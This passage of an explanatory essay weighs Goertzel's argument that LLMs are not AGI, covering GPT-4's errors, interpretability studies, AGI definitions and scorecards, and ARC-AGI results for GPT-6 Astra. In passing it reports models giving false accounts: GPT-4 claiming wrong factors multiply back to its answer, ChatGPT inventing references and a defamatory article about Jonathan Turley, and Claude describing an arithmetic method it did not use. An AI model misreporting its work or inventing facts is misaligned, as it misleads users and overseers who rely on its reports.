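GPT-4 used a reasonable method and wrote a correct first equation. It then treated the greatest common divisor of $n$ and 18 as a divisor of the greatest common divisor of $n$ and 45. This is false, since the true values are 6 and 15. It gave 5 as the greatest common divisor of $n$ and 18, but 5 does not divide 18. The teacher who ran the test remarked that any of his students could have caught this with a calculator. Goertzel takes such mistakes as a sign that GPT-4's descriptions of a procedure were not connected to the procedure itself.

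Reasoning models can now solve most problems of this kind without tools. They do well even on the AIME, the harder contest that this one is a qualifier for.

The other example is a multiplication, 598,384,893,993 × 9,499,944:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 5,683,836,626,346,792 |
| True product | 5,684,622,983,379,436,392 |

The first three and last two digits of the model's answer are right, but the middle is wrong and three digits are missing, so the answer is about a thousand times too small. Goertzel calls it close in magnitude and credits the model with good estimation, but this is true only of the leading digits. When the user asked GPT-4 to factorise its answer, the reply included a list of primes and the false claim that they multiplied back to the original number. Their product is about 2% too large. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) also reports that the model could not reliably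 add or multiply.

In 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues reproduced a similar pattern in a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. It learned the first and last digits of the products but not the middle ones, each of which depends on many pairs of input digits. When they added a training signal that made the network keep a running sum, it learned the whole task, which showed that the network could represent a solution that the usual training had failed to find.

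A Python interpreter solves multiplication completely for a user. Goertzel objects that a student would instead build an internal model of the problem. Bai's result partly supports him, since ordinary training didn't produce the right internal procedure, but it also shows that a different training signal can.

### A logic puzzle and university science

At a conference in June 2023, the logician Selmer Bringsjord presented a puzzle that GPT-4 failed: find an integer $n$ such that, if $n$ is prime, then every positive integer is prime. Any integer that isn't prime works, such as 4, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true whether or not the second half is. GPT-4 could explain this rule but didn't apply it.

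By September 2023, GPT-4 with a code-running plugin answered this one puzzle correctly. It isn't clear whether the plugin was the reason, because OpenAI was also updating the model. Testing later models on the puzzle would now show little, because its answer has been online for three years.

SciBench covers more ground, with university textbook problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. It requires numerical answers, so a model can't pick the most likely of four options. No system in Goertzel's survey exceeded 36%, even with tools. GPQA Diamond is a later test of similar subjects, with multiple-choice science questions written by people who have or are working towards doctorates. GPT-4 scored about 39% on it and GPT-5 about 86% without tools, where guessing gives 25%. SciBench requires longer calculations than GPQA Diamond, but so does competition mathematics, where the same models improved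 just as much. Models now fail far less on university science, mainly because of changes to the models themselves.

### Invented references and other falsehoods

In one of Goertzel's cases, a user asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists. It supplied five with links, but none of the references existed. One link led to a paper on grain mixes for the layers under a road. In a more serious case, ChatGPT named the law professor Jonathan Turley as a sexual harasser and cited a Washington Post article that the newspaper had never published.

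In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues ran a similar test of GPT-4o on mental-health topics and found that it fabricated 20%. The topics differ, so GPT-4o may have improved on GPT-4, but these results show no sign of it. A search tool helps more, because the model can copy a reference from a page that exists, though it can still misreport what the page contains.

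For facts in general, the rate depends heavily on whether the model is willing to decline a question. In September 2025 OpenAI published a comparison on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, with no access to search:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly, but it made about a third as many errors because it declined to answer far more often. This change came from training, and it fits the view that hallucination persists partly because developers reward guessing. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 made 33% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.2. Better training and search have both reduced hallucination but not eliminated it.

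### Poems

Goertzel asked GPT-4 for a poem on the beauty of failure in the style of the 1950s Beat poets, who mostly wrote free verse. GPT-4 used Beat subjects such as jazz and smoky streets, but wrote in neat rhyming stanzas. It still used some rhymes after he asked for none, and it kept writing in stanzas after he asked it not to. Asking for fewer clichés made no difference. He thought the results were worse than Allen Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure".

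Goertzel judged the poems himself and knew which were GPT-4's, so his judgment is criticism rather than an experiment. When Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran a blind test in 2024, ordinary readers couldn't tell GPT-3.5's imitations of famous poets from the real poems, and on average they rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand. That explanation is compatible with Goertzel's complaint, since clichés are easy to understand.

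In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had judges trained in creative writing compare AI and human prose. The judges strongly preferred passages by human writers to those that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote from a prompt. But after the researchers fine-tuned a model on one author's complete works, the judges preferred the AI's imitation of that author. On a smaller scale, Goertzel had similarly found that a small model trained on his own fiction and that of the novelist Philip K. Dick wrote better song lyrics than GPT-4, though he called the result "bald imitation".

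The models' default style is therefore still banal, but additional training can remove much of that banality. There is much less evidence on fundamental inventiveness, because imitating an existing author doesn't require it.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model has an abstract representation or a large store of special cases, so they have also examined the networks directly. The classic case is Othello-GPT, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in 2022. After training on 20 million random games of Othello, the model proposed an illegal move only about once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers trained a second network, called a probe, to read the model's activity, and it recovered the state of nearly every square.

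A probe may find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity to represent a different board. The model's proposed moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could reach it. This shows that the model uses the representation to choose moves. Neel Nanda later found that the representation is simpler than the original team had thought. The network records whether a square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it belongs to Black or White.

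Goertzel dismisses Othello as a toy world. The training games cover the relationships between its squares, but they include only a tiny fraction of possible games. Li's team also trained a version of the model after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on those games, it still made almost no illegal moves, whereas a model that had only memorized games would have failed.

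Later studies looked at models trained on ordinary text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a simple probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the activity of Meta's Llama 2. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic that included Gurnee traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and several of its findings bear on GPT-4's failures:

- **Combining facts.** When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the network first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".
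- **Looking ahead.** In rhyming couplets, the model represented a possible final word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different rhyme.
- **Arithmetic.** To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, as a textbook would.
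- **Invented facts.** The model's default was to decline questions about people. Recognising a name switched this default off, and the researchers could make the model invent facts about an unknown person by activating the same signal.

These results contradict the claim that a text-trained model only recombines surface fragments, and the rhyming result also contradicts Newport's claim that LLMs can't look ahead. The arithmetic result supports Goertzel, because the model's explanation did not match what it did. The Anthropic team warned that its methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so these cases may be unusually clear.

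Other experiments support Goertzel's suspicion that the models' pictures of the world are patchworks. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes through New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers forced it to take occasional detours, its performance fell sharply. In 2025, they trained another transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted positions well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it did not learn Newton's law of gravity.

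These models show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent world model, but they were small and each was trained on a single kind of data, so they don't show that a frontier LLM has the same defect. Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict can produce such a model. Goertzel's claim that LLMs store knowledge as special cases is therefore too strong as a general description, but it remains plausible for domains where special cases are enough to predict the training data.

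## Scoring the models against definitions and tests of AGI

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, has supported three ways of deciding whether a machine has it. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical measure of intelligence. In 2023 he helped colleagues at Google DeepMind draw up a scale of levels, on which ChatGPT already counted as an early form of AGI. Later, when o3 was among OpenAI's newest reasoning models, he agreed with the AI researcher François Chollet's rule of thumb that AGI has arrived once it is no longer easy to find problems that untrained people can solve and AI can't. Gary Marcus reported that Legg added that the problems should be cognitive, and said that by this criterion "we're not there yet".

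In the same exchange, Goertzel said that AGI, as its pioneers meant it, included a human-like ability to apply experience to very different situations, and that no LLM-centred system he had seen came "remotely close". Musser points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. A verdict on GPT-4 or its successors therefore means little unless it specifies the definition used.

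### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extracted the common features of experts' informal definitions of intelligence and turned them into mathematics. Their central idea is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a job. The measure is

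$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that no total exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments have more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth.

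Nobody can compute this sum for an LLM or a person. It has infinitely many terms, and no general procedure can find $K$, because ruling out every shorter program would require knowing which of those programs ever finish running. $K$ also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice strongly affects the scores, and they therefore called the measure "entirely subjective".

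Researchers can estimate a score by sampling, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 when they tested simple learning agents using random programs as environments. To do the same for an LLM, an experimenter would have to decide how to turn observations and rewards into text, how much history to keep in the context window, and which harness to use. The harness alone made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so an estimate would depend on the experimenter's choices as well as the model.

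Goertzel agrees that it is unclear how an LLM compares with an individual person on this measure. He is confident only that LLMs fall far below humanity as a whole, which is also true of any individual person.

### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, treat performance and generality as separate axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Their scale has five levels above "no AI":

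| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that followed instructions about toy blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
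| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. GPT-4-class models therefore counted as "Emerging AGI".

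Goertzel called the same models narrow. The disagreement arises partly because Morris and colleagues classify systems by what they can do and deliberately ignore how they do it, so Goertzel's argument about how LLMs store knowledge does not affect the level they assign a model. But they also say that a general system must be able to learn new tasks. They classify ChatGPT as general even though it lost whatever it learned in a conversation when the conversation ended.

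*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, still reports that systems from about 2024 are classified as "Emerging AGI". As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the classification scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered.

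The scale also has no test attached. Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or set the share a system must pass, saying only that it would probably be very high but less than 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no procedure exists for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that those decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a sequel to *Levels of AGI*, proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match. It criticises existing tests for covering only part of human cognition and for lacking sound comparisons with people.

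There is no agreed test for AGI, so anyone can assign a system a level. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes Astra as "competent AGI". But Forrester uses "competent" for a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, whereas DeepMind's Competent level requires the skill of a median practitioner across most cognitive tasks. Astra could easily meet Forrester's standard without meeting DeepMind's.

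### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives models numerical scores. Its more than 30 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its scorecard is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores vary together. The scorecard covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

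| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
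| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is

$$9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57$$

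Twelve of the 30 points that separate the two models come from sight and sound: four for visual processing, six for auditory processing and two for working memory that involves images. Those gains made the models more versatile, but they have little bearing on Goertzel's main complaint, which is about abstraction. The 13 points gained in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning are more relevant.

The scorecard also has a low ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems can't score higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, but if Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 earned it full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, that would add just three points to GPT-5's total. A model that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90.

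Both models scored zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model that can't keep learning has to be given the same context again in every interaction. Developers compensate with very long context windows and search tools, which they describe as "capability contortions" that hide the missing ability. Counting saved notes as memory would raise the score.

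The equal weights are the easiest part to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects that a system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new from one session to the next.

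*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that don't let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Within working memory, GPT-5 scores 100% for text, 50% for combining text with images or sound, 25% for images and 0% for sound. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44%, while the geometric mean is 1.9%. The geometric mean is above zero only because the calculation replaces the zero score with a tiny positive number.

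A strict geometric mean seems too severe a correction, because it would give a person with no memory storage a score of zero. Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored normally on IQ tests. But he needed care for the rest of his life, which supports the view that an ordinary average is too generous.

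Whether a test counts physical abilities affects the result even more. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch, movement and several other abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that appear in a standard list of human abilities but not in the scorecard. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half of its score for generality, so a system with none can't score above 50%, however well it reasons.

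A deeper problem is that tests psychologists designed for people may not be valid for machines. People's cognitive abilities tend to be correlated, so a short test of recall also gives some evidence about abilities it doesn't measure, but the same may not be true of an LLM. In 2023, Morris and colleagues warned that researchers should check whether such tests are valid for computers before using them. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how a machine may pass a test by using a shortcut, or fail it because the format is unfamiliar. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, used such a shortcut by responding to people's body language.

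### Jobs, coffee and college

Other researchers have proposed practical tests of whether a system can do useful things that people do. Nilsson's employment test measures how much paid human work machines can do. He wanted a single system that could be taught thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose machine for each. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues think this definition corresponds to their Virtuoso level, two levels above Competent.

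The closest evidence on Astra comes from tests of office and computer work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives OpenAI's figures. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% in 75 minutes each. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating multi-step workflows. Office and computer tasks make up large parts of many jobs, but a worker who failed at more than half of the workflows would not keep the job. The tests also exclude physical work, which Nilsson's criterion includes.

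Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a robot enters a house it has never seen, finds the coffee, the machine, the water and a mug, and makes a cup of coffee. Most adults can do this easily. A chatbot can describe every step, but the robot has to search cupboards, recognise an unfamiliar machine and recover from spills.

Robots made progress on household work in 2025. In April, the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its π0.5 model could put dishes in the sink and make beds in homes that were not in its training data, though it didn't always succeed. In November, the company reported that a later model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. That model had practised on the same kind of task, with people correcting its mistakes, whereas the coffee test requires a new kitchen and a new machine. Progress on longer chores was slower.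 In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a set of 50 household tasks in a simulator, the winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO that October, and planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it could not yet do alone.

These results are about a year old, so robots may well be better now. They also matter for the argument about LLMs, because Physical Intelligence built π0.5 by further training a vision-language model on robot data. If such a system eventually passes the coffee test, a descendant of LLMs will have passed it. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a robot that plans well can still fail because of poor hands or cameras.

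Goertzel's own proposal is the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as other students do and earns a degree. Today's models could pass many of the examinations. The hard part would be learning from a lecture and building on it months later, working with other students, and getting to the laboratory. An online degree would be a more direct test of what Goertzel says LLMs lack, because it would require years of cumulative learning but no body.

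### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. He later agreed on ten with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, as the terms of a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. None of the ten requires a robot. Seven of them resemble skilled but ordinary work:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and summarise it accurately;
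- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
- translate mathematical proofs from prose into a form that a computer can check.

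For the other three, AI has to produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, with little or no human help. They would count success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, and a system can't reach eight without at least one of these three achievements. Almost no person would pass, so the test sets a higher standard than Legg's criterion or the Hendrycks scorecard, and a system that failed it could still match a well-educated adult.

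Astra converted OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer can check. This is close to the last of the seven ordinary tasks, though that task requires a model to do this for arbitrary proofs. The proof itself might qualify as a prize-level discovery if it survives scrutiny, but a different and more capable OpenAI model produced it.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society's report of 10 September 2026 draws the same distinction between models. It separates direct evaluations of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable evidence, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*.

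The ARC-AGI-3 results are direct evidence, and the ARC Prize Foundation ran the test independently. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the test's levels. The society also cites scores that OpenAI reported for Astra in mathematics, computer use, software and professional work, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These scores are also direct evidence, but OpenAI, which sells the model, produced most of them.

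For two well-known tests, the society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Morris and colleagues had already dismissed this kind of test because they thought it measured how easily people are fooled more than it measured intelligence.

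The other is the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from its design. This test works much better for programs with hand-written rules than for LLMs. Developers can't fully explain most of what an LLM writes, including its mistakes, so a model could pass without being creative.

The report says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. It surveys tests that include robots working in open environments, automated laboratory science and driving, but the evaluations it describes for Astra all involve work on a computer. As Diario TI points out, the lack of such evaluations doesn't show that Astra would fail. A language model may also be the wrong thing to test for physical tasks, unless someone connects it to a robot.

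The society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. Goertzel chairs the society, and this conclusion suits his long-held position and his competing project. The society also took several of the older tests from a survey presented at its own conference, and one of them, the robot student test, is Goertzel's. But the society treats the evidence carefully, and ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI based on ARC Prize's own benchmark.

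Forrester's analysts reached the opposite verdict by looking for learning, collaboration and the ability to build tools. They acknowledge that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

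Researchers could fill several gaps in the society's comparison without using a robot. They could repeat Jones and Bergen's experiment with Astra, ask it about a film released last week, or have independent graders complete the Hendrycks scorecard.

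## Tests on new problems, from puzzles to research mathematics

Goertzel holds that an LLM's abilities are limited to the tasks its training text covers. If so, it should fail on problems unlike anything in that text. Researchers have tested this with puzzles that have unfamiliar rules, familiar problems with small changes, and mathematical questions that nobody had answered.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

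François Chollet designed the best-known of these puzzles to go with a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With some weighting left out, his measure is

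$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are what the system knows before it starts the task, and experience is the information it receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is high when the training examples supply little of the solution. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a new board game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. GPT-4's broad skills are weaker evidence of this kind of intelligence than they seem, because its training text covered so many of the tasks people gave it.

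*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of it. Defining intelligence as efficient learning is still useful here, because Goertzel says LLMs can't learn new things well.

Nobody can measure an LLM's priors and experience precisely, so Chollet also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then applies it to a new input. The puzzles require basic ideas about objects and shapes, but no language or school knowledge.

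A puzzle in this style might begin with an input grid that has a blue square of four cells at the top left, a red bar of three cells and a single green cell, and an output grid that keeps only the blue square. The rule could be to keep whatever is blue, square, at the top left or largest. The second input has another blue square at the top left and a yellow bar of five cells below it. Only the yellow bar remains in the output, so the rule must be to keep the largest shape. The solver then gets a grid with a red L of six cells and several smaller shapes, and has to return only the red L. Most people would see this in seconds, but the next puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

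### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first version went unsolved for five years. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. GPT-4o, a later model in the GPT-4 family, solved about 5%. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains such scores much as Goertzel does. It argues that LLMs without extra reasoning can only retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, and reports that the latest models of this kind still did poorly in March 2026.

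Reasoning models did much better. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. Three months later, the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the released version of o3 scored 53% on the first test and 3% on the second, where the foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on the second test nine months after that paper.

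| Version | GPT-4-class models | Early score by reasoning models | A later high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 5% (GPT-4o) | 53% (o3, May 2025) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Close to zero | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | None published | Below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

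The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two of its more than 400 untrained participants solved each puzzle. No single person had to solve them all. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues gave ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 people, who on average solved about 64% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set. The best models now score much higher than the average person on ARC-AGI-1.

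AI systems still use far more resources than people do, which matters if intelligence is defined by efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that efficiency differs more than a thousandfold even among AI systems with similar accuracy.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the change is meant to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

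The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. They ran random players for up to a million steps to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes on each level. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for longer without lowering its score. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. The score falls with the square of the ratio of the model's actions to the baseline, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit.

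ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and compressed the conversation when it grew too long. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best result in each harness:

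| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard scores rise unevenly with reasoning effort. Low effort scores worse than none, possibly because the model loses its private reasoning after each action, whereas without private reasoning it has to put more into its notes. In the adapter, effort hardly changes the scores.

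OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

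The adapter therefore gave Astra no hints about the games, but it let the model remember its own thinking, as the human players could. The 99.9% score is the fairer measure of whether an LLM-centred system can work out an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also measures whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. That comparison greatly exaggerates how much the model improved.

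The improvement was still large, since Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings. But Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% under standard conditions. The developers of the harness ran that test themselves. If outsiders can reproduce the result, much of the ability that seemed new in Astra was already present in an earlier model.

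Astra's play is also evidence about Goertzel's first premise, that LLMs recombine special cases. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for positions, lengths and sequences of moves. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and patrolling guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This looks like building an abstract model of something new. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won.

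ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI. It said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small and predictable, with fixed rules and a definite end. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly objects that the whole benchmark series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Astra also kept what it learned only until each game ended, so the result is not evidence that it can retain what it learns for longer.

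### Familiar problems with small changes

The other common test of recombination is to alter a problem that a model can already solve. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated versions with new names and numbers. Many models did slightly worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o hardly changed. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is

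$$44 + 58 + 88 = 190$$

but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 percentage points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by about 17.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied that most of the losses from new names and numbers were small enough that they could be due to chance. They also noticed that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. Their criticism doesn't explain the stronger result, which is the effect of the irrelevant remarks.

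Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported the Tower of Hanoi failures that Marcus took as a blow to LLMs. It also used three other puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could increase step by step. Near the difficulty at which the reasoning models stopped solving the puzzles, they began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't prevent the failure.

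In a reply he wrote with an AI model, Alex Lawsen found two faults in the test. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the test marked models wrong for not solving them. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs 32,767 moves, too many to list within the models' output limit, though models could write a short program that printed them. But several models had already failed with about eight to ten discs, where the answer would have fitted, so the original finding was real for those models, though weaker than its title suggested.

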